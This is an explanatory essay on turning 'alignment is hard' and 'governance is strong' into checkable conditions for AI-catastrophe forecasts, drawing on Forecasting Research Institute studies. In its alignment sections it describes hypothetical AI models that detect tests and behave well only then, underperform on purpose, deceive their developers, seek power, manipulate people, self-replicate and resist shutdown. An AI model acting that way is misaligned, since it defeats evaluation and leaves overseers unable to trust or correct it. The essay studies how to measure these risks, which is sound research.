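# How "alignment is hard" and "governance is strong" are turned into conditions that can be forecast

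## What a conditional forecast asks, and why its condition must be checkable

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, supposing that another has happened. A hydrologist might put the chance of a flood next month at 2%, but at 30% if more than 100 millimetres of rain falls in a single day. The 30% is the conditional forecast. Researchers have begun to collect such forecasts about artificial intelligence, mostly about its worst possible results, such as human extinction. Many of the conditions in that debate concern alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, or governance, the laws, treaties and institutions through which states might control the technology. People want to know how likely catastrophe is if alignment proves hard, or if governments respond strongly.

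Two people can agree that "if alignment is hard, catastrophe is likely" and mean very different things. A safety researcher may mean by "hard" that nobody will find a way to control systems much smarter than their makers, which would itself make catastrophe likely. An engineer may mean that alignment will take more time and money than AI companies have budgeted, which is true of many problems that people went on to solve. "Likely" is also vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can stand for a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context. They add that forecasters whose predictions look wrong have stock defences, such as saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A vague condition gives them another defence, because they can say that alignment was never hard in the sense they meant.

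### The arithmetic

Giving probabilities as numbers avoids the vagueness of "likely". The notation follows *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. U is the outcome, here the catastrophe, and c is the condition.

- P(U) is the probability a forecaster gives the outcome with nothing supposed.
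- P(c) is the probability that the condition comes about.
- P(U|c), read "the probability of U given c", is the probability of the outcome supposing that the condition has come about.
- Relative risk is P(U|c) divided by P(U). A value of 2 means that the forecaster would think catastrophe twice as likely on learning that c had happened.

The words "on learning" matter in that last definition because a condition can be evidence for an outcome without causing it. Learning that a patient has a fever raises the probability that they have flu, though the fever did not cause the flu. McCaslin and colleagues did not require their conditions to cause anything.

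Either c happens or it does not, so P(U) has to be a weighted average of the two cases. This is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example. A forecaster thinks a catastrophe is 25% likely and some condition is 20% likely. The forecaster's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the condition comes about and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each case, these two estimates average to the original 25% (0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%). The relative risk is 6.2 divided by 25, or about a quarter, so the condition would be good news.

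The second term in the formula can't be negative, so P(U) can't be lower than P(U|c) × P(c), the probability that the condition and the catastrophe both happen. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 5%, the condition at 50%, and catastrophe given the condition at 20%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the last two imply a 10% chance that both happen, which is twice the 5% given for catastrophe overall.

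McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters they surveyed often gave incoherent answers at first, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The survey software compared the numbers after each question and prompted forecasters to revise any that conflicted, and the researchers followed up on answers that were still incoherent at the end. The final answers are therefore coherent partly because forecasters were pressed to correct them. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether people make good conditional forecasts.

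The rule implies that the relative risk, P(U|c) / P(U), can be at most 1 / P(c). A condition that a forecaster thinks is 10% likely can multiply the risk by at most ten, and one that the forecaster thinks is 50% likely can at most double it. Loosening a threshold makes the condition more likely and so lowers this limit, even if the forecaster's views about AI stay the same. Comparing relative risks between two versions of "alignment is hard" therefore means little without the P(c) for each.

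A high relative risk also doesn't make a condition worth watching, since the condition may be so improbable that the forecaster never expects to learn anything from it. For this reason McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by "percent of maximum value of information", the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is zero for a forecaster who is sure and highest at 50%:

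Percent of maximum = [H(U) − P(c) × H(U|c) − P(not c) × H(U|not c)] / H(U)

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%. For the forecaster at 25% in the example above, the entropy is 0.811 bits at the start, 0.335 if the condition comes about and 0.878 if it doesn't. The condition has a one-in-five chance of coming about and would cut the risk fourfold, but learning whether it comes about removes only about 5% of the uncertainty on average, which is its score.

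### Conditions that a stranger could check

This arithmetic doesn't make "alignment is hard" checkable. Suppose a government is told today that the risk is 25%, and that it will be 6.2% if a certain condition holds by 2030. In 2031 somebody has to be able to tell whether the condition held, or nobody will know whether the 6.2% applies. The condition is also the only part of the forecast that anyone can use to hold the forecaster to account, because the outcome lies decades away and, if it is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

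Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, which are rules that decide whether the answer to a question is yes or no. They call writing these rules operationalization. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. This is a reasonable topic for a question, but it becomes a forecasting question only when the rules leave no room for dispute about what counts as "major".

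Decision analysts used the "clarity test" long before anyone applied it to AI. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, described it in *Decision Analysis* (1988) as a way to make sure that "we know what we are talking about". An event passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading could say whether it happened. Howard later added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement. "Alignment is hard" therefore fails the test, because even a clairvoyant who knew about every experiment and accident of the century would need to be told what counts as hard.

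Even careful wording can fall short of this standard. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, discusses a question about AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of "economically relevant domains". The clairvoyant would need a list of those domains to answer it. People who disagreed sharply about the danger gave nearly the same odds that such AI would arrive by 2100, but Karger allows that they may have pictured different degrees of change.

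A question can also pass the test and still be impossible to settle in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe includes a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A clairvoyant could say whether that happens, but no human institution will ever be able to. A condition has to meet a stricter standard than the outcome, because ordinary people must be able to settle it from ordinary records by a given date.

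To make a vague condition checkable, the question writer replaces it with a proxy, an event that stands in for it. For example, "governments respond strongly" might become "the United States and China sign a treaty on AI safety". If they sign the treaty and then ignore it, the question resolves yes even though the intended condition does not hold, which is a false positive. If both countries pass strict domestic laws but never sign a treaty, it resolves no even though the condition holds, which is a false negative. Tightening the criteria to exclude empty treaties would reduce false positives but might well add false negatives, because a sound treaty could then fail on a detail.

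A question can also be clear but useless. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, draw a mock forecasting tree for AI catastrophe whose first branch is whether the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. That question is easy to resolve but has no bearing on AI. They describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Some questions are easy to resolve but may not bear on the risk, while others clearly bear on it but are hard to resolve. They recommend asking a mixture of both.

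### Two studies, with overlapping samples

Much of the public evidence on how such conditions work comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. For the conditional trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom had worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees first gave P(U), the probability that the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events, normally for three successive dates, that were each at least 10% likely and would raise P(U) a lot. For the events they chose, they gave P(U|c), the probability of U if event c happened. The researchers found the experts through recommendations and do not present them as typical.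 Thirteen of the 21 put the probability of extinction from AI above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, gave quick judgements on all of them, spending about a minute on each question. After seeing these judgements, the researchers chose thirteen questions for a slower survey, eleven of their own and two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked the superforecasters to spend around 20 minutes on each. Eleven people the report calls "concerned experts" each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question got only four to six expert answers. In groups this small, one extreme answer can greatly change the average.

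Five colleagues of the researchers chose the thirteen questions in the experts' place, but their preferences matched the experts' poorly. Some of the 64 interview questions that nobody rated slowly at this stage may therefore have suited the experts better than the ones they saw.

The other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, eleven concerned about AI and eleven skeptical. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would shift their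 estimates. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Numbers from the two projects aren't exactly comparable, because U differs. In the trees project, U was extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, it was existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a collapse that lasts a million years. The projects also aren't independent, so any agreement between them is partly due to the same people answering twice. All eight superforecasters in the trees survey had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the researchers drew the survey's eleven experts from the collaboration's list of candidates. In a reply to a reader of its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute described "substantial overlap" between the collaboration's concerned participants and the survey's experts.

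### What the question writers were trying to do

The interviewers in the trees project deliberately left resolution criteria out of the interviews, because experts' time was limited and experts are not especially good at drafting rules. The experts supplied prompts, which were conditions in everyday words, and an in-house team wrote the criteria. For each prompt, one writer drafted several versions from the interview notes, colleagues commented, and the interviewer had the final say.

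The team worked from a template. It told writers to think of several distinct ways to operationalize the prompt before settling on one, and to compare them on these points:

- how much of what mattered in the prompt each version captured, and how efficiently;
- the most obvious cases in which it would resolve falsely, in either direction;
- how clear-cut and practical it would be to resolve;
- how much mental effort it would demand of forecasters.

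The template served two main aims. The writers wanted to keep as much of the prompt's original intent as they could while making the question highly resolvable. They also wanted to raise its value of information by adjusting thresholds or removing elements that made a yes or a no too certain.

These aims can conflict. Karger and colleagues explain the reason for the second with two examples from nuclear risk. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would transform anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but it is so improbable that forecasters would expect to learn almost nothing from a question about it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people is far likelier but would barely change the estimate. A good question falls somewhere between the two. Interviewees in the trees project tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, duller ones. McCaslin and colleagues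 say that the question writers sometimes altered questions to make them more probable, usually by removing conditions, which also made the forecasters' task easier.

But an expert who joins two requirements with "and" may mean that neither is alarming without the other. Removing one requirement makes the condition more likely to be met, lowers the ceiling on relative risk, and leaves forecasters considering a milder event than the one the expert described. Experts gave P(U|c) for their own prompts, but the interviewers did not ask for P(c), an omission they later regretted. Without P(c), nobody can calculate how informative an expert's original condition was or how much of its value survived the rewriting.

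## Measuring hard alignment by test results and incidents

Test scores, accident reports and death tolls are the most obvious proxies for hard alignment, and there is a good case for using them. Anyone can look them up, so a skeptic and a pessimist can agree that a model scored 40% on a test, or that 200 people died, without trusting each other's experts, which they usually don't. In the adversarial collaboration, seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question would not change their estimates even if prominent alignment researchers halved theirs. The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments for danger, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates.

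Observable events also make it possible to score forecasters. One common score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is zero. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores −0.22, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30.

However, the score covers only P(c). A forecaster can be good at predicting test results but bad at judging what they imply about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial check on the second skill by surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions have resolved. The respondents' new estimates of catastrophe should roughly match the ones they said they would hold given those results.

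All this assumes that the proxy still measures what the expert was worried about. Readers can judge this in the trees project because the appendix prints each expert's prompt above the criteria that replaced it. The rest of this section refers to questions by their codes, such as LT30.

### A failed test

The expert behind LT30 imagined plotting whatever measure of alignment exists in 2030 against the size of AI models, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them). The measure should rise with model size. The expert would be alarmed if it fell three standard deviations below its trend as models grew ten to a hundred times larger, and if the expert then spent two months trying to fix the problem and failed.

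The criteria compare the largest publicly released model in 2030 with the most similar model that is at most a tenth of its size. The question resolves yes if the larger model scores three standard deviations worse on an alignment benchmark that alignment experts pick in a survey. The criteria no longer include the requirement of two months of failed repairs.

The writers may have dropped the failed repairs because nobody could check one anonymous researcher's private efforts, and because removing a requirement makes a yes more likely, which was one of their aims. But the failed repairs were the only part of the prompt that concerned difficulty. A problem is hard if it resists effort, and a failed test alone doesn't show that. For example, the largest model of 2030 might score badly because its developer rushed the release, and a routine fix might restore the score a month later. LT30 would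 still resolve yes, even if alignment were easy.

The criteria could have kept some of the lost meaning in a checkable form, for example by requiring the same developer's next large model to show the same decline a year later, after everyone had had time to work on the problem. Even this would not show whether people had tried to fix the problem and failed, or had not tried. To show that, the criteria would also need to record effort, such as money spent or published attempts at a repair.

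The criteria also treat a flat trend differently from the prompt. The prompt required alignment to fall relative to a rising trend, so a flat line could have met the condition. The criteria require the larger model to do worse than the smaller one outright, so a flat line resolves no. The criteria don't specify whether the standard deviations measure the spread between models, between repeated runs of one model, or between items on the test, and these could differ a lot. A panel of experts may substitute an equivalent figure. The panel and the survey that picks the benchmark bring a good deal of opinion back into the question, which was attractive because it didn't need any.

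### What an alignment benchmark measures

Even if everyone accepts the benchmark and the arithmetic, the score may reflect something other than alignment, most likely general capability. For example, a hypothetical honesty test might count the true answers a model gives to 100 factual questions. A small model has learned 60 of the answers and reports 95% of those, so it scores 57. A large model has learned 95 and reports only 80% of those, so it scores 76. The large model is less honest but scores higher, because the score depends on knowledge as well as honesty.

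This problem especially affects LT30 because it compares a large model with a small one, and the large one will normally know more. A better benchmark would count only the questions that a model has shown elsewhere it can answer. On that measure, the small model scores 95% and the large one 80%, which makes the decline clear. Tests of whether a model chooses the ethical option or spots a harmful request need the same care. A model can do well on them by understanding what the examiner wants, but that doesn't guarantee it will act the same way when doing a real task.

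A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, its score doesn't show how it behaves outside tests. More testing would average out ordinary measurement error, but it would not remove this error if the model recognised the new tests as well. Larger models are likely to be better at noticing that a scenario is artificial, so this error, too, probably grows with size. Developers can unintentionally add to it by training a model on material that resembles the benchmark, until it does well on that kind of question but no better elsewhere.

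These errors mostly make the larger model look more aligned than it is. A yes on LT30 despite them would be fairly good evidence that alignment had really declined, but not that the decline was hard to reverse. A no would be weak evidence either way, because the errors could have hidden a decline.

### Success that never arrives

Another approach is to wait for success and treat its absence as the condition. The prompt for CX70 was just that aligned AGI does not exist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The question resolves yes if, by 2070, no AI system meets all four of these requirements:

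- **Knowledge.** It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in each of the 57 subjects of a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and averages at least 90%. For comparison, the writers noted that the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, averaged 43.9%.
- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.
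- **Alignment tests.** It performs well on all state-of-the-art alignment tests, according to a panel of experts, who also choose the tests.
- **Expert belief.** In a representative survey of leading human AI safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned and not deceptively so. Fewer than 10% of respondents are less than 50% confident.

The fourth requirement is a sensible response to models that recognise when they are being tested. The writers evidently didn't think good scores on alignment tests would be enough, so they added people who could discount those scores. As a result, anyone can check the half of the question about capability, but the half about alignment depends on a panel and a survey.

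The question's logic causes more trouble than its wording. A system must pass all four requirements to count, so "no aligned AGI" is true in several very different worlds. In one, powerful AI exists and nobody can control it, which is presumably what the expert feared. In another, AI research has stalled and there is no AGI to align. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters had this world in mind, since on average they treated a yes as mildly good news. In a third, a perfectly safe system exists but too many researchers doubt it. If five of the 50 researchers who answered a survey were less than 50% confident, the doubters would make up exactly 10%, and the system would fail.

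Requiring that AGI exists would exclude the stalled world. The condition would then be closer to "people built AGI and could not align it", though it would still not show how hard they had tried.

A popular question on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold is whether OpenAI will announce by June 30, 2027, that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. A blog post or press release declaring success is enough for a "yes". That is easy to check, but it shows only that OpenAI has claimed success, which the company has an interest in doing.

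The adversarial collaboration produced a more promising version. One question was whether, by 2030, anyone would build a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well across a wide range of tasks. To qualify, the model must withstand inputs designed to make it fail, and there must be sound theoretical reasons to believe that it always will. Several of the concerned participants said the question mattered to them because of the theoretical requirement, since meeting it would mean that researchers understood such models far better than they do now.

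Building a model that can't describe violence is a useful proxy because it is a definite engineering problem that resembles alignment, though few people care much about having such a model. If several well-funded teams tried for years and failed, that would be evidence that controlling a model is hard. But the criteria don't require that anyone has tried, and a company might see no market for a chatbot that can't do tasks such as summarising a war novel.

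### Deception and shutdowns

Many experts expected hard alignment to show itself through things going wrong in the world. The prompt for ZD30 described an AI system that does something bad or deceptive once deployed, followed by an analysis which finds that this was no mistake. Under the criteria, any one of three events before 2030 is enough:

- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend. The company, a government or a regulator investigates, and reports that the system deceived its developers or deployers, or may have done so.
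- An unintended action by such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, intentionally misrepresented its goals, or did something equivalent.

The damage threshold is very low. The writers point out that a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000 on average. The third route has no damage threshold and doesn't require a deployed system. If a lab designs a scenario to induce its model to lie, observes the model lying and publishes the result, the question resolves yes.

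That is far from the prompt, and it makes the answer depend on how open the labs are as well as on how their models behave. Labs that look for deception and report it are behaving responsibly, but a lab that never looked, or kept its findings to itself, would help the question resolve no.

ZA50 has a similar flaw. Its prompt was about conflicts with an AI system that cause people to shut it down. The question resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy a system they spent at least $5 million developing, after it shows "power-seeking" behaviour. Seven kinds of behaviour qualify, including taking over a bank account, trying to manipulate people into acting for it, interfering with weapons and evading its developers' attempts to restrain it.

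In the prompt, the conflict causes the shutdown, but the criteria require only that the shutdown come "after" the conflict. Companies routinely retire old models. If a model once tried to manipulate a tester, and its developer withdrew it two years later because a cheaper one had come out, a literal reader could resolve the question yes.

The criteria also treat a successful shutdown and a failed one alike, even though a developer that notices trouble and switches the system off has shown that its controls work, while a system that can't be switched off is an emergency. The proxy does worst with a third case, which resolves no: a developer might see the same behaviour and leave the system running because it made money.

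### Counting disasters

Questions about large-scale harm avoid some of these difficulties because people would notice hundreds of deaths even if a lab didn't cooperate. Three of these questions show how the writers handled the rest of what the experts said.

| Question | Harm required | Must it recur? | How the cause is settled | What else the prompt required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JL50 | 200 deaths or $2 billion of damage | Yes, at least two years later | No rule given | Deceptive AI, no good ideas for a remedy, little political interest |
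| HS40 | 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, caused by a company worth or earning at least $1 billion | Yes, within five years, with the same general type of damage | A panel finds that it would not have happened without the company's AI | Companies that do not respond to feedback |
| PV50 | 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage | No | Later analyses cannot blame it entirely on human error or malice | Leading researchers think that current technology cannot make the largest models understandable |

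JL50 lost the most when it was turned into criteria. It describes misaligned systems whose deceptions were already killing people or causing financial losses, while nobody had good ideas about what to do and politicians took little interest. The criteria count two disasters. Their writers seem to have used the second as a sign that nobody had found a remedy after the first, and the two-year gap leaves time to look for one.

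This is better than having no measure of resistance to effort, but the two disasters could be unrelated. A faulty trading program could lose $2 billion in 2038, and a badly designed control system could kill 200 people at a chemical plant in 2046. Neither would have to involve deception, and engineers might understand each within a week. The criteria can also fail to detect that alignment is hard. If the first disaster frightened governments into banning every system of that kind, there might never be a second, even though nobody knew how to make such systems safe.

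HS40 is tighter, because the second disaster has to cause the same general type of damage as the first. But a different company can cause it, so the firm in the prompt that keeps doing harm despite complaints need not exist. The dates are also somewhat confusing, because the question is listed under 2040, but the first disaster can happen as late as 2045 and the question resolves in 2050.

A fourth question, ZD40, is meant to measure whether the damage from alignment failures is declining. Its prompt described a world in which people still have no good way to deal with these failures but find them tolerable enough to carry on. The criteria require AI accidents to cause either damage of at least 0.001% of the world economy ($1 billion in an economy of $100 trillion) or at least 1,000 deaths. The damage from 2037 to 2040 must also be within 30% of the worst three-year total since 2030. If damage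 is still close to its peak after a decade of experience, people have probably not solved the problem. Of all the incident questions, this one comes closest to measuring how much alignment problems resist efforts to solve them without relying on anyone's opinion.

PV50 keeps the idea of difficulty by dropping that ambition. It requires both the accident and a judgment by Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of AI models, that reliably understanding the largest models won't be feasible by 2060. If Olah is unavailable, a panel names a replacement. The accident is observable, but only Olah's judgment bears on whether the problem is hard.

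### Why more incidents need not mean worse alignment

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of times people use AI, multiplied by the chance of a failure on each use and by the share of failures that somebody recognises and reports. Only the chance of failure has much to do with alignment.

Suppose systems become five times less likely to fail on each use, while people use them twenty times as much. There will be four times as many failures. If the share that gets reported also doubles, recorded incidents will rise eightfold even though alignment improved fivefold.

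Even for the gravest incidents, the count depends on how much AI is used. PV50's threshold of 100 deaths can be read as a one-year total across many incidents. A self-driving system used in tens of millions of cars could pass that total while killing far fewer people than the human drivers it replaced. This is why safety statistics for cars and aircraft usually give deaths per mile or accidents per flight. None of the incident questions here adjusts for use in this way. ZD40 comes nearest, but it scales damage to the size of the world economy, which is a poor guide to how much people use AI. One expert offered a prompt about frequency, that it "becomes common" for ordinarily trained systems to take mildly power-seeking actions, but the writers never completed criteria for it.

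Reporting practices affect counts of small incidents most. A database compiled from news stories contains the failures that journalists heard about and thought worth covering, so its count will rise when the press takes more interest in AI and may fall when readers lose interest. A law requiring companies to report serious failures would raise the official count in its first year even if the systems behaved as before. Someone conditioning on "more than 500 reported incidents in 2030" would partly be forecasting press coverage and legislation. Strong governance could also make alignment look harder, by revealing failures that companies would otherwise have kept quiet.

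Counts of scientific findings have the same weakness. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals". These are intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any final goal. Both groups thought the idea was important, but one concerned participant objected that examples would not be very difficult to produce. The number of published examples depends on how many researchers look for them.

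Raising the threshold reduces the dependence on reporting, since a disaster that kills 10,000 people will be recorded, but people can still disagree about what caused it. Rosenberg and colleagues met this problem while their project was still running, with a question about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. They had to add clarifications on two days in May 2023. Drone attacks in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous. A fall in a company's market value was not "damage". Resolving the question would also take expert judgement, because more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to believe that the disaster would not have reached the threshold without advances in AI since 2022.

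### Testing for dangerous abilities

Waiting for disasters is an expensive way to learn, so some questions rely on evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities beforehand. The best known came from the adversarial collaboration and concerns ARC Evals, an organisation since renamed METR, which assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question is whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a project with similar aims will conclude that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

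- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help;
- acquire the resources they need to operate and replicate;
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The evidence has to come from real conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. The evaluating project sets its own standard for what counts as effective. If several projects disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

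Because evaluators go looking for the problem, the result depends less on chance and publicity than an incident count does, and nobody has to get hurt. But the question measures what models can do, while alignment concerns what they are inclined to do. The shorter version of the question was labelled "Evidence of misalignment", though a perfectly obedient model could satisfy it by copying itself whenever an evaluator told it to. Conversely, the answer would still be no for a badly misaligned model that was too weak to survive on its own.

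One skeptic objected that a model might have the abilities only in a barely adequate form, that the abilities could meet the criteria without leading to harm, and that a positive finding would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards. The third ability is also vague. A model that rents space from several cloud companies and restarts itself whenever one copy is deleted has resisted shutdown in a sense. Breaking into a guarded data centre and running there undetected would be much harder, and the criteria don't specify which of these evaluators should look for.

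Even so, this was the study's best question for bringing the two sides closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and calculated how much they would expect the answer to narrow each pair's disagreement. In the median pair, the skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly more, while a no would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance of a yes, and the study reports an expected gap of 21.5 points.

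A simple weighted average of the two gaps is closer to 21.7. The published figure appears to come from measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, finding that it would shrink by 5.35%, and reducing the original gap by that percentage. Either way, the gap is expected to narrow by only about one point, and all of that narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators do not report the three abilities by 2030. That could happen because the models lacked the abilities, the evaluators failed to elicit them, or the models detected the tests and performed below their ability.

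## Measuring strong governance by treaties, laws and compute limits

Governance looks easier to observe than alignment. Governments publish their laws and treaties with a date on them, and nobody has to look inside a model to learn whether a parliament has voted. But people who say that governments "respond strongly" can mean at least four things:

- **Adoption.** A government passes a law or signs a treaty.
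- **Enforcement.** Somebody checks whether developers comply and penalises those that don't.
- **Reach.** The rule binds the developers whose systems could cause a catastrophe.
- **Effect.** The rule makes catastrophe less likely.

Governance is strong only if its rules reach the leading AI developers, are enforced, and require substantive changes. A country with no AI industry could enforce a ban on advanced AI perfectly without binding any leading developer. A treaty that the United States and China signed and then ignored would have reach but no enforcement. A rule enforced on every leading developer would still achieve nothing if it required only paperwork.

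Most people care about the effect of governance, but effect is an odd condition for a forecast. If c means "governance that brought the risk close to zero", then P(U|c) is close to zero by definition, and the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which laws to pass. Question writers therefore have a good reason to define c by a stage before effect, but most choose a much earlier one, adoption.

### What became of the experts' prompts

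One expert in the trees project imagined a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China, Israel and others to coordinate very strongly on alignment, led by a team experienced in existential risk. The criteria McCaslin and colleagues give for this prompt, MD40, require an intergovernmental organisation by 2050 with a budget of at least $20 million. Its explicit purpose must be to promote and verify adherence to standards for AI development, and its members must include the United States and China. A panel of leaders from alignment organisations must also agree that the people running it understand the existential risk.

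The condition leaves out the disaster and uses a $20 million budget in place of "very strong". For comparison, the writers noted that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had about $76 million in 2020, nearly four times as much. The threshold also isn't adjusted for inflation, so at 2.5% a year, $20 million in 2050 would buy roughly what $10 million bought in 2023. A better measure of strength might be the organisation's budget as a share of what the leading AI companies spend, since it would have to keep up with them.

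MD40 does better on reach because it names two countries that are home to many leading developers. But it requires only that the organisation's purpose be to verify compliance, so one that never carried out an inspection could qualify. It could also resolve no even if governance were strong. For example, the two countries could agree on strict limits and let their existing agencies inspect each other's data centres without creating a new organisation.

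MQ30 moved further from its prompt, which was that there would be no progress on AI discourse or regulation by 2030. The expert suggested measuring this by the tone of coverage in the *New York Times*. The question resolves yes if two things are true:

- Global private investment in AI exceeds $500 billion by the end of 2030, and has grown by at least $30 billion a year on average over the previous three years.
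- In a Pew Research survey, or one like it, fewer than 70% of people in the median country say that the development of AI has mostly been bad for society.

Neither of these conditions is about regulation. The question may rest on the assumption that serious regulation would hold investment back, or that progress in discourse means public alarm. But if a licensing law reassured the public, investment might keep booming and opinion might stay mild, and the result would be "no progress". A stock market crash could make the question resolve "no" even if no country had regulated AI.

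The prompt for HP27b gave four examples of large positive political or social changes: a person whose name the report redacts running for president and doing well, an alignment-friendly culture among young machine learning researchers, progress on emulating the human brain, and a popular push on biosecurity. The criteria keep the example about young researchers, whose attitudes a survey would measure, and add a test of political attention. Within some one-year period, speakers in the US Congress must mention "AI safety", "AI alignment" or related terms at least as often as "environment", "sustainability" or related terms.

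A senator who calls AI safety a hoax adds as much to that count as one who introduces a licensing bill. The comparison with "environment" is also badly chosen, because politicians use that word about business, schools and national security too. Congress could pass a strong AI law after a short debate and still fall far below the threshold. VL70, which combines hard alignment with political neglect, also relies on a count of mentions in Congress.

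LQ50 contains the most explicit treaty clause. Its prompt was a low degree of cooperation between the United States and China on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. To resolve yes by 2050, the question first requires that joint work by Chinese and American authors make up less than 10% of international collaborations on AI publications. At least one of three further conditions must also hold:

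- The United States has treaties or substantial intergovernmental agreements with other countries on sharing, developing or prohibiting potentially transformative AI, but has none with China. A panel of governance experts judges which agreements concern such AI.
- Either country restricts exports of advanced chips, or of the technology for making them, to the other for more than ten years between 2030 and 2050.
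- American imports from China, or exports to it, fall by at least 30% from their 2022 level, after inflation.

The treaty clause requires the United States to have an agreement with somebody, but it leaves open how much the agreement has to do. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this did not amount to a formal agreement. The statement probably wouldn't count under LQ50, but a slightly longer text with both signatures might, even if it didn't change how either country develops AI.

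Export controls show how much the choice of proxy can matter. In LQ50, a long-lasting chip restriction is evidence of poor cooperation, and so of weak governance. Someone who thinks the main task is to keep computing power away from reckless developers would count the same restriction as strong governance.

The two prompts most directly about missing or inadequate regulation never received criteria. In CG30a, an AI system with free access to the internet substantially runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange, and no regulations govern the alignment of such systems. In CG40, the world has not responded to powerful AI by adequately building up appropriate regulation. McCaslin and colleagues mark both as "not completed", and explain only that some of the questions they left out of the survey have no criteria. Writing criteria for CG30a looks feasible, since lawyers can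 check whether a law exists. CG40 is much harder because "adequately" is a claim about the effect of regulation.

Two other prompts, both from one expert, describe an inadequate response to harm caused by AI. In CX30, AI locks many people out of an important part of their lives, such as their bank accounts, and the response is inadequate, perhaps just "security theater". The criteria set detailed thresholds for the harm but omit the response. In CX50, AI systems kill people on a large scale and the policy response is again insufficient. This time the criteria include the response. After an incident that kills more than a million people, a panel must conclude within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. This is a rare attempt to measure the effect of a response, and it depends entirely on the panel's ability to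 estimate the risk of an event that has happened once.

### A compute limit anywhere in America

McCaslin and colleagues included popular questions from forecasting sites alongside the experts' own. One of these, STQ236, is Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022). It resolves yes if any US federal, state or local government legally limits the amount of computer hardware or computing power ("compute") available to individuals, projects, companies or other entities. A rule that regulates AI, cryptography or cryptocurrency counts only if it restricts "the general amount of resources available".

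Suppose Congress required a federal licence for every very large training run, and regulators refused most applications. This might well not count as strong governance under the criteria, even though many people would call it the strongest AI governance in the world. A company without a licence could still own as many chips as it liked, so the law would restrict one use of the hardware without limiting the general amount. The law would arguably limit the compute available to a "project", which the criteria also mention, but the word "general" makes this the weaker argument, though not a hopeless one.

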